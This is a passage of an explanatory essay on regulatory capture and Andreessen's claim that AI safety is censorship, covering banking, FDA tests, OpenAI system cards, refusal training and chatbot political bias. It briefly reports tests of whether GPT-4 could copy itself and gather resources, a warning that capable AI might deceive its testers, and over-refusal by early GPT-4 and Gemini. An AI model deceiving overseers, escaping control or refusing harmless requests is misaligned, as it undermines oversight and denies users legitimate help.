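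Russell (2023) addressed the other two points on *Today*, a health technology podcast. He had been chief information officer of a 16-hospital system that used one of Epic's competitors, and he had criticised what Epic charged outside developers. He said that hundreds of vendors existed when the law passed and that the law treated them alike. In his view, Epic won because it was the only vendor with a single system for hospitals and clinics, which let doctors in both see the same records. It also had fewer failed installations, partly because it refused to sell to customers who would not follow its plan. Epic later gained still more customers because more nurses and doctors already knew its software and hospitals that used it could easily share records.

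The three payments can also be explained by the companies' alleged misconduct. eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its software and paid kickbacks to customers. Greenway Health paid $57 million over similar allegations. Practice Fusion paid $145 million over allegations that it took money from opioid companies and built alerts into its software to increase opioid prescriptions. That last case is hard to see as protection for Epic. Practice Fusion also fits the theory poorly because it was a newcomer with a different, advertising-funded business model, and it had reached the market under the same rules.

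The accusation about the fines fails, and the one about the feature list is unproven. But Russell's account omits that when the government spends $38 billion on a fixed schedule, the companies that gain most are those with finished products, as Epic had. This could have happened without Faulkner arranging it. Russell agrees that Epic made a lot of money from the programme and that its growing dominance deserves watching.

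### Covid tests

Gurley's last full example was the rapid antigen test for Covid, a cheap strip based on technology some 80 years old. Germany evaluated 122 vendors' tests and approved 96, and they sold there for about 75 euro cents each. In the United States, he said, only three vendors' tests were widely available, including Abbott's, and prices were several times higher. The official in charge of approving tests at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had previously worked at Abbott for four years.

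An official's previous job is a reason to examine his decisions closely, but it doesn't show which applications he should have approved. The FDA also required more evidence before sale than many European countries did, and that alone would have left the United States with fewer approved tests and higher prices.

By Gurley's figures, Germany approved 96 of 122 tests and rejected 26, more than a fifth, which people might otherwise have relied on to decide whether to visit an elderly relative. A public body checked each product against a standard, and nearly a hundred sellers remained to compete on price. The German case is evidence against slow or narrow approval, but it is also an example of approval that worked, and an AI licensing scheme could copy it if its tests were public and quick.

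Gurley also cited a more systematic source, a 1999 Morgan Stanley study. According to TubeGraph's summary, the study found that landmark regulation tended to improve returns for the largest companies in an industry and often failed to increase competition. It is stronger evidence than any one story because it covered several laws. But good shareholder returns can also come from a boom, or from a rule that helps customers too.

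### What happened to the banks

Gurley mentioned banking only briefly, saying that the number of new American banks fell to nearly zero after the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform Congress passed in July 2010. Andreessen made more of it. He wrote that the reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, whose collapse would do so much damage that the government has to rescue them. He said the big banks "coopted" the law and are now "much, much larger".

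The record on size looks like this, with total assets in trillions of dollars at the end of each year:

| Bank | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Bank of America | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Citigroup | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Wells Fargo | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| All four | 6.0 | 7.6 | 11.0 |

Andreessen is right that the four banks as a group grew in dollar terms, though Citigroup grew by less than inflation. But their combined assets rose from about 42% of a year's American GDP in 2007 to about 50% in 2010, then fell back to about 42% in 2022. Much of the early growth also came before the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2008 JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia, and Bank of America bought Countrywide and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. The government often encouraged these deals because the alternative was another collapse.

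The number of banks and savings institutions insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) did fall by nearly two fifths, from about 7,700 at the end of 2010 to about 4,700 at the end of 2022. It had fallen by almost the same proportion between 1990 and 2002, partly because of deregulation, as states and then Congress lifted limits on where a bank could open branches.

The decline in new banks is the best evidence for Gurley. More than 150 opened in 2007, and fewer than ten from 2011 to 2016. But only about 30 opened in 2009, so most of the fall came before Dodd-Frank. The financial crisis explains a good part of that, and interest rates then stayed near zero, which narrowed the gap between what banks earned on loans and paid on deposits. The FDIC also contributed in 2009 by extending the period of extra supervision for many new banks from three years to seven, a change it reversed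 in 2016. That rule was not part of Dodd-Frank, but it supports Gurley's general point that rules can discourage entry.

It is also less clear who wanted the law than Andreessen suggests. The largest banks lobbied hard against much of it, including the new consumer protection bureau and the limits on trading with their own money. Smaller banks also lobbied, and won exemptions from some of the supervision. The Act required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for the biggest banks than for others, whereas a rule designed to burden newcomers would do the opposite. But it did not break up the biggest banks, and the Senate rejected an amendment to cap their size by 61 votes to 33. If the big banks did co-opt the reform, they most likely did so here, by keeping a rule out of the law.

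Compliance costs small banks more in proportion to their size, so Dodd-Frank probably gave big banks some advantage over them. Andreessen makes the stronger claim that the big banks took over the law and grew because of it, but that doesn't follow from the fact that they are larger now.

### The opposite lesson from finance

The Australian economist John Quiggin drew a different lesson from banking in his reply to Andreessen's October manifesto. He observed that financial companies may generally introduce any new product that complies with the rules for existing ones. He thinks this "turned out very badly", especially in the years before the 2008 crisis, and more recently with cryptocurrencies, in which Andreessen is heavily invested.

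The best example is the credit default swap, a contract in which one party agrees to pay another if a borrower defaults. It works like insurance, but in 2000 Congress exempted most such contracts from regulation, as the dealers had asked. The insurance company AIG sold swaps on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it linked to mortgages, without setting aside enough to pay if the market fell. When it did, the government had to rescue AIG in September 2008 with an initial loan of $85 billion.

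Quiggin does not want this lesson applied everywhere. His version of the precautionary principle requires innovators to show in advance that a product won't do harm. He notes that most people accept this requirement for medicines, though nobody wants it for restaurant menus. As an example of caution that went well, he cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which geneticists worked under restrictions while they studied the risks of recombinant DNA. He credits the process with showing fairly convincingly that genetically modified food is as safe as other food. He is not persuaded by the apocalyptic scenarios for AI, but he has not seen a convincing argument that rules them out, so he would slow development until people understand the consequences.

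An investor could answer that banks in 2008 were among the most regulated businesses in the country. The rules encouraged them to hold highly rated mortgage securities by requiring less capital against these securities, and the ratings came mainly from three officially recognized agencies. Both accounts are partly right. Bad rules led to the failures in the regulated parts of finance, while a lack of rules led to those in the unregulated parts, and the industry had lobbied for both arrangements. Gurley's history describes companies capturing new rules, but the swaps exemption shows that they can also profit by blocking them.

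### What carries over to AI

A bank has always needed a charter, which is a licence to operate, yet the United States had about 18,000 insured banks and savings institutions in the mid-1980s. A licence therefore does not by itself produce a cartel. Whether it does depends on how hard the licence is to get and what the holder must do to keep it. Local business people could get a bank charter with a few million dollars of capital, which left the market open, whereas the airline regulator kept its market closed by approving no new trunk airline for decades.

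The "too big to fail" comparison applies less well to AI. Big banks can borrow cheaply partly because lenders expect the government to rescue them. Nobody in 2023 expected the government to rescue an AI company on that scale, so licensing would not have given OpenAI this advantage. The concerns about compliance costs and required features do apply. If a regulator based its AI safety tests on the leading laboratory's methods, a startup with a different design could fail them for reasons unrelated to safety.

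The 1996 Act tried to open telecom markets that governments had closed for most of a century, whereas an AI licence would add a barrier to a market that was already open, though expensive to enter. That makes licensing riskier than anything in the Act. But local telephone wires were very expensive to duplicate, and nothing about AI gave one company similar control over its competitors' access to customers.

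In his reply to Gurley, Blank agrees that incumbents rig regulated markets, but points out that Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and SpaceX all broke into one, and that Gurley sat on Uber's board. He advises startups to hire lobbyists early and choose investors who know how to deal with regulators. Uber and Airbnb are weak evidence about licensing, though, because they often started business first and argued with city officials later, when they already had customers who would complain if the service disappeared. A licence required before release would prevent this, which is the point if the product might be catastrophic and a serious drawback if it is not. SpaceX is a closer match, since it needed government permission for each launch and still overtook the incumbents, but it also had a very rich founder and NASA as a customer.

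Levin says the FCC's great advantage was its expertise, because experts can recognise and correct mistakes. He doubts that any part of the government has comparable knowledge of AI. The comparison can support either side. A new agency without experts might rely on the leading laboratories to explain the technology, which is how capture often begins. But the FCC also lacked expertise at first, and without an agency the government will keep depending on the companies for its knowledge of AI.

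## The argument that AI safety is censorship

Besides the capture argument, which concerns who may build AI, Andreessen makes an argument about what AI may say. It appears in the part of his June 2023 essay that asks whether AI will "ruin our society". He summarizes the fear he is answering as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." He thinks the people who hold this fear are about to censor AI as they have already censored social media.

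### From social media to AI

Andreessen starts with the word "alignment", which AI researchers use for making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. He asks whose values the system is supposed to follow. He also claims, wrongly, that the word belongs to people worried about social harms, who took over the subject from those who feared extinction. Researchers who feared a loss of human control were already using it in the mid-2010s. But his question about values is a good one, because someone at an AI company decides how a chatbot will talk about abortion or immigration, and its users have little say.

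Andreessen, who says he had "a front row seat" for the fights over trust and safety on social media, concedes that "there is no absolutist free speech position". Every country makes some content illegal, he writes, and nearly every society rules out child pornography and incitement to violence, so any service that carries or generates speech will have some restrictions. By October he was less accommodating, and named "trust and safety" as part of a "mass demoralization campaign" in a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

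His second lesson is that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He says that once a company has a system for restricting even terrible content, government agencies, activists and other organisations will demand more and more restrictions on whatever they dislike. This can start with restricting something as small as one hurtful word or a false report that the Pope is dead.

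A slippery slope argument is a fallacy only if there is no reason to expect one step to lead to the next, and here there are some reasons. Once a platform has moderators, a written policy and software for deleting posts, adding another category of banned posts takes little extra work. The groups that want a category added are organised, while the people whose posts would disappear are scattered, and most don't know it yet. Olson gave a similar explanation for why producers out-lobby consumers.

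Andreessen thinks the fight over AI speech will matter more than the one over social media "by a lot", because AI is likely to be "the control layer for everything in the world". He doesn't define the phrase, but given the AI tutors and advisers he predicts, he presumably means that people will learn, work and make decisions through these systems. If a chatbot leaves out an argument, the user may never learn that it exists, whereas the author of a deleted Facebook post usually notices, and other people can often find the same claim elsewhere. One model may also talk to hundreds of millions of people. Though Andreessen doesn't spell this out, his regulatory capture argument supports his censorship argument, because if licensing left only three or four AI companies, an official who wanted to suppress an opinion would have to pressure only those few.

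The passage contains no case of an AI company going too far, as Gordon (2023) noted in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*. Andreessen could have cited ChatGPT's refusal of some prompts about hateful, violent or adult subjects, or Musk's complaint about "training A.I. to be woke". Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, objected that Andreessen never addresses the question in his own heading, whether AI will harm society. He also doubted that the people who fear AI are the people who want speech codes, since Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". Jacobs is right about Yudkowsky, and most of the scientists who signed the extinction statement had no part in moderating social media.

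### What the links lead to

Andreessen gives most of his evidence through hyperlinks. He supports his claim that governments and activists put social media companies under "massive pressure" by linking to an article on the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk, Twitter's new owner, gave to a handful of journalists from December 2022. They showed staff arguing shortly before the 2020 election over whether to block a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and the FBI sending Twitter lists of accounts to review. Many Republicans saw this as proof of government censorship. Twitter's lawyers, who by then worked for Musk, told a court in mid-2023 that the documents did not show government coercion.

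He also links to a post by Andrew Bailey, the attorney general of Missouri. Missouri and Louisiana had sued the Biden administration in May 2022, claiming that it had made platforms suppress conservative opinions about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

The sentence about who pushes companies down the slope mentions three kinds of organisation and has three links, apparently one for each:

- For government agencies, a letter of April 2023 from Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. It accompanied a subpoena to the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda.
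- For activists, Color of Change, a racial justice group that had helped organise an advertising boycott of Facebook in 2020.
- For nongovernmental bodies, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms. In 2020 it helped run a partnership that reported misleading posts about the election to the platforms. By the partnership's own count, they acted on about a third of the links it reported, so it had real influence but could not make them do what it wanted.

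Another link leads to a January 2023 report by the Observatory, OpenAI and researchers at Georgetown University. It considered how propagandists might use language models and listed possible countermeasures, including limits on who could use the models. The report is Andreessen's best evidence that concerns about social media were moving to AI, and some of the same people were working on both. But it was about organised propaganda campaigns, and it did not endorse the measures it listed.

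Andreessen says that the censors go as far as "nakedly felony crimes", and he links to two civil rights statutes in the federal criminal code. Section 241 punishes people who conspire to threaten or intimidate someone for using a constitutional right. Section 242 punishes an official who wilfully deprives someone of such a right, although this is normally a misdemeanour if there is no violence. The linked pages contain the text of the statutes but no example of anyone breaking them. Section 241 is also an awkward law for a defender of free speech to cite, because in March 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey under it for posting fake advertisements that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025.

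Bailey and Jordan were both Republicans pursuing the Biden administration, Bailey in court and Jordan in Congress. They may have been right, but the links led to their accusation and not to the administration's defence.

### What became of the Missouri case

Missouri's suit was a good test of the accusation, because a court could order the government to hand over its messages to the platforms. On 4 July 2023, four weeks after the essay, Judge Terry Doughty barred much of the Biden administration from urging platforms to remove lawful posts. An appeals court agreed that some officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the companies, but struck down nine of the ten parts of his order.

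In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*, without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment. As Howe explains in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, the majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had shown no "concrete link" between what officials did and the restrictions on their posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had moderated similar content long before the officials became involved. Jill Hines, who campaigned against vaccine and mask mandates, had the strongest claim of the plaintiffs, but Facebook had begun to act against her pages before almost all of its contact with the White House.

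Barrett also found mistakes in Doughty's account of the facts. Doughty had described a system at Twitter for handling "censorship requests". According to the record, a White House official had wanted Twitter to take down an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a portal for reporting such problems.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that senior officials had "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook" for months and that "Facebook repeatedly yielded." Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave this account some support in a letter to Jordan. He wrote that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" the company over COVID posts, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly, but that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. So the pressure was real, but the number of posts that would have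 stayed up without it is much harder to determine. The ruling left the companies free to keep making these decisions, and a column in Communications of the ACM concludes that the government is still mostly free to try to persuade them.

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. By then the two sides largely agreed, and two scientists among the plaintiffs had left the suit because they had taken jobs in the health department they were suing. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General and two other agencies, for ten years, from threatening to punish five named platforms over the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false. The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) describes the deal more broadly, as stopping the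 three agencies from pressuring platforms to suppress speech.

The parties also agreed that nobody should treat the settlement as an admission of any fact. *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, nonetheless includes the line "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech", though no court ultimately made that finding. Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general.

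### Moderation after 2023

Some platforms were already loosening their rules when the essay appeared, which is evidence against an inevitable slope. Andreessen allowed for "certain exceptions", which Gordon identified as Twitter and Substack, a newsletter service. a16z had invested in both. But YouTube, which was not one of them, had announced four days before the essay appeared that it would stop removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Twitter had stopped enforcing its policy on COVID misinformation in November 2022, and after it was renamed X, it operated with far fewer moderators.

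Meta, on whose board Andreessen sits, followed in January 2025, ending its US fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It kept automatic filters for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, which is close to the minimum that Andreessen had said nearly everyone accepts. Later that year YouTube offered to readmit people it had banned under its old COVID and election rules.

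The slide down the slope is therefore not inevitable, and companies can reverse it. An admirer of the essay could reply that the reversal took Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter and a new president, and that other countries kept adding rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act that October. Both laws allow large fines for companies that do too little about certain harms. That reply is fair, but it describes a political contest that either side may win, rather than an inevitable outcome.

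Pressure on technology companies has also come from the Trump administration, not only from "the American coastal elites" among whom Andreessen placed the censors. In July 2025 the president signed an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing. In October the Justice Department asked Apple to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple did. The Missouri settlement covers neither the department nor the company. Officials of either party may be tempted to use their influence over technology companies, which makes Andreessen's fear more widely applicable than he suggested and his choice of culprits less convincing.

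### From weapons to opinions

None of this shows whether a rule against AI-made weapons, or against systems that escape human control, would become a rule about opinions. A ban on "misinformation" can easily expand because someone has to decide what is true, and Alito noted that the posts suppressed during the pandemic included information about the origins of the virus. Testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers or help a novice make nerve gas doesn't require anyone to judge a political claim.

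The secrecy of nuclear weapons design, which American law has required since 1946, is a rough comparison. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others published similar information. Americans remained free throughout to argue about whether the country should have such weapons.

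Other restrictions did spread. In the 1990s, export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had to sue to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. Open-source AI developers have reason to worry about that precedent. In Britain, the telephone company BT built a filter to block images of child abuse, and in 2011 a court ordered it to use the same system against a website offering pirated films. This closely resembles what Andreessen describes, and the filter began with material he agrees should be off limits. But the filter was extended to copyright infringement and the export rules to computer code, and both are still some way from opinion.

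Several AI rules do address speech and catastrophic risk together. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, published in July 2025, covers weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also "harmful manipulation", which a regulator could interpret much more broadly than the other three. AI companies likewise call both kinds of restriction "safety". Even so, a company can loosen one kind while tightening the other. In February 2025 OpenAI told its models to discuss controversial subjects more freely, and in July it added stricter protections against biological weapons to one of its products.

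Andreessen himself accepts some restrictions on AI. In his section on criminals, he writes that if someone identifies a new bad use of AI, "we ban that use". By his own slippery-slope reasoning, that ban should lead to further restrictions, and he doesn't explain why it would not.

His fear is more persuasive as an objection to licensing, because a company that needs an agency's approval has a reason to please the agency on other matters. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, objected to a monologue by Jimmy Kimmel and hinted at consequences for the stations that carried his show, which need FCC licences. ABC took the show off the air for several days. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views on guns.

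An AI agency like the one Altman proposed would have had similar influence over what chatbots say, even if its written rules covered only weapons. Congress could reduce this danger by publishing the tests in advance and limiting the grounds for refusing a licence. It could also require the tests without creating a licence.

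## The two meanings of "safety" inside AI companies

AI companies made Andreessen's comparison with social media easy to believe by using the word "safety" both for stopping a chatbot from writing something offensive and for preventing a catastrophe. They often discussed both goals in the same document and sometimes used the same technique for both.

### What OpenAI counted as safety

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve "safety challenges". The first few include false statements, "harmful content" such as hate speech, and bias against particular groups. Later ones include weapons, cyberattacks and "risky emergent behaviors", such as a model seeking power that nobody meant it to have.

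OpenAI tested for these dangers in different ways. It built automatic tests to measure how often the model produced hate speech or advice on self-harm or crime. To test for the danger of a model escaping control, it gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The center concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI did not let the center fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), so someone determined to misuse it might have got it to do more.

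More than 50 outside experts also tried to make the model misbehave. Some worked on chemistry, biological risks or nuclear risks, and others on fairness, misinformation or "industry trust and safety", so people from social media moderation did help to decide what GPT-4 should refuse. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers tended to be highly educated and to have ties to English-speaking Western countries, which had probably influenced how they probed the model's "politics, values, and the default behavior". This resembles the complaint about coastal elites in Andreessen's essay, which came out three months later.

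In a footnote in the card, OpenAI discussed who decides what is harmful. Its example was a filter that passes a love story about a straight couple and flags the same story about a gay one, so OpenAI was worrying about a different group of people from the one Andreessen had in mind. But OpenAI also distinguished between text that a user does not want and text that the company does not want to provide, and admitted that restricting the second is harder to justify.

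OpenAI's later system cards kept both subjects together. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers "today's safety challenges as well as frontier risks". The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, has a section called "Safety Evaluations" on harmful content, bias, false statements and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risks separately, under its Preparedness Framework.

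The framework then had four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, a model's ability to act on its own, and persuasion. Persuasion was the category most likely to have confirmed Andreessen's fears, since a rule about it could be extended to political argument. The persuasion tests for GPT-4.5 had little to do with politics. In one, the model tried to talk another model into handing over money. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to its usage policies, so the company's catastrophic-risk category no longer had a connection to speech.

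The usage policies still mix the two meanings of safety. The October 2025 version forbids harassment and the development of biological weapons in the same short list, and bans political campaigning and lobbying a little further down.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, mostly from the internet. At that stage it will continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe. The company then trains it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in its basic form has four steps:

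1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt, and contractors rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' rankings.
4. The first model practises on many more prompts and adjusts itself to get higher scores from the reward model.

If contractors rank a polite refusal above a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse that request and others like it, including ones no contractor saw. This saves a lot of work but makes refusals imprecise. An early version of GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI later tested for such mistakes, for instance by checking that GPT-4.5 would still translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish.

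For GPT-4, OpenAI added a grader, also a copy of GPT-4, that checked each answer against written rules. The grader rewarded the model for refusing when the rules required it and for answering harmless requests. OpenAI said GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor.

Political opinions can enter a model through the rankings as well as the rules. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If most people in such a small group prefer one answer about gun control to another, the model will learn that preference even though nobody at the company asked for it.

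Andreessen's slippery slope argument looks plausible when it comes to training, since a company that has trained a model to refuse questions about nerve gas needs only new rules and examples to train it to refuse jokes about women.

### Who does the work

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided this work among three teams. Safety Systems worked on the misuse of existing products, Preparedness on catastrophic risks from the company's next models, and Superalignment on how people might control systems more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

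Political bias was mainly the concern of a separate group, the Model Behavior team of about 14 people, which shaped ChatGPT's personality. In September 2025, OpenAI moved that team into the larger group that does the later stages of training. The people checking that ChatGPT was fair to Republicans were therefore probably not the ones checking whether it could help a novice grow a virus. Both groups' work still went into the same training process, and an outsider who read only that OpenAI had improved its model's "safety" could not tell which group's work had contributed.

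### "Safety", "alignment" and "notkilleveryoneism"

Andreessen blamed the confusion over terms on the people worried about social harms, who he thought had introduced "AI alignment". He added that the people who feared extinction were frustrated by this and now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

The term "alignment" came from the people who feared extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of a "value alignment problem" in November 2014. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, announced a research programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Their worry, which did not involve hate speech, was that almost any goal is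 easier to achieve with more resources, so a very capable system would have reason to take resources that people need and to deceive anyone who tried to change it.

*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traces the word "alignment" from Russell to Yudkowsky in 2015, and then to OpenAI and DeepMind. One participant gave nearly the opposite account to Andreessen's, believing that people concerned with extinction preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to include other ethical and security problems.

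The people who feared extinction had also helped to broaden "safety". *Alignment and safety, part one*, by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, describes the adoption of the term around 2015 as an effort to make the subject respectable by including ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper with Dario Amodei as first author, used a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase as its main example.

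"Alignment" then lost its narrow meaning too. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same writer, this happened after GPT-3, the predecessor of the ChatGPT models. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions. The techniques used to make such models follow instructions came partly from alignment research, and companies began to use the word for getting a language model to do what they wanted. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* is more critical, arguing that the work no longer addresses human extinction and mostly builds "a product that people will pay for".

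Andreessen was right that by 2023 a company could describe a refusal to write hate speech as alignment. But he should have recognized where the word came from, because one of the links in his passage leads to a page on aligning AI with human values from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter asking for a pause.

He was also right that the change frustrated people. In October 2022 Nate Soares, one of the two researchers who had defined "aligned" in 2014, objected even to "safety". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), he wrote that he cared about alignment, and that he could already see the meaning of that word slipping. Yudkowsky campaigned for "notkilleveryoneism", a name too ugly for anyone to borrow for something milder, but it never caught on outside a small circle. In March, MIRI (2023) used "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", as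 though the two terms meant the same thing. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* called the new name an "amusing proposal" and had little patience with Yudkowsky's complaints about changing language.

### Measuring political slant

This history mattered to Andreessen's readers mainly because the chatbots did not seem politically neutral. In January 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT fifteen political orientation tests, and fourteen placed it on the left. The method was crude, because such tests force a choice and few users talk to a chatbot that way. That August, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the 62 statements of one such test to ChatGPT, and the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52.

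In a larger 2025 study, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked about 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the answers as leaning left. They thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left and Google's least.

The *Washington Post* adapted this method in June 2026. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) describes how the newspaper asked each chatbot more than two dozen questions, required answers of 30 words, and switched off personalisation. Journalists then decided whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* gives these shares for four of the six companies:

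| Company | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 70% for left-only answers. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, scored 50%, although Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles".

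The percentages fit a test of thirty questions, so each answer is worth about three points. Anthropic's and xAI's left-only scores therefore differ by a single answer, but the gap between OpenAI and Google is much too wide to explain this way. Google's model nearly always presented two sides, even though a 30-word limit makes that hard.

The *Post* measured whether an answer was one-sided, not whether it was wrong or unpopular. OpenAI's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support, and for higher taxes on the wealthy, which most Americans also support. In The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026), the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall says that most political questions have no answer that everyone knows to be true, because answering them takes values as well as facts. The article also quotes Jillian Fisher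 of the University of Washington, who found in experiments that people tended to move towards a chatbot's bias after a few exchanges, regardless of their party.

The companies' own figures are much more favorable. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for faults such as presenting one side or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI said that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed any sign of bias. It also found that strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

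OpenAI's figure of one in 10,000 does not contradict the *Post*'s 80%. OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's responses, and most people ask it about homework, recipes or code, so even a badly slanted model could score well. The *Post* asked only about politics, so its kind of test is better for learning how ChatGPT handles a political argument.

A month later, Anthropic took another approach. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans', and checked whether they put equal effort into both. Its best model scored 95% for even-handedness, behind Google's at 97% and xAI's at 96%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, but it probably wasn't trying to flatter itself, since it published results that put two competitors ahead.

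It is less clear how the slant gets in. Rozado found in 2024 that models were close to the political centre before human-feedback training, while the finished chatbots were on the left, which suggests that the training is responsible. But he considered the result inconclusive because the models often gave incoherent answers before that training. The Decoder suggests that Grok, xAI's chatbot, leans left because it learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs. Both explanations may be partly true. A left-wing safety team cannot be the whole cause, since Musk and Gab had good reason not to employ one.

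### Gemini's images

The most damaging episode for the companies came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot began to generate images of people. Users soon found that a request for a German soldier from 1943 could produce Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Gemini also drew Black and Native American founding fathers and a female pope. Some users reported that it would draw a Black family but declined to draw a white one.

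Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that image generators tend to draw the same kinds of people unless someone corrects them, so the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. He said the tuning had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable".

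Andreessen wrote on X that the output was exactly what its designers wanted. He was partly right, because Google had chosen to make the people in its pictures more varied without telling users. But Google cannot have wanted pictures of Black Nazis, which offended nearly everyone, including the people the tuning was supposed to please. Still, Google had intervened for social reasons without testing the result properly, which gave Andreessen the example his essay had lacked eight months earlier.

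The censorship argument has much less to do with catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's first framework for severe dangers, published in May 2024, covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own and the automation of AI research. A mistake in Gemini's images of popes is not evidence about whether those dangers are real.

### What the overlap means for catastrophic-risk work

The overlap matters most for misuse, which companies prevent largely by having their models refuse requests. Users can't easily check a company's judgement that some piece of virology is too dangerous to explain. If its chatbot argues only one side of most political questions, a conservative has some reason to doubt the company's judgement on other subjects, and calling every restriction "safety" adds to that doubt. *Alignment and safety, part one* concedes that racial and gender bias were major targets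 of the first safety work on language models, which later made it easier for opponents to dismiss fears of extinction as "wokeness". Outside tests like the Alignment Research Center's can reduce this distrust, since they involve no political judgement.

The risk of losing control of an AI system has even less to do with speech rules. Refusal training rewards a model for answers that its raters approve of, but Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that good behaviour in tests would not be enough for a system that could deceive its testers. Adding or removing rules about offensive speech in ChatGPT would not solve this problem.

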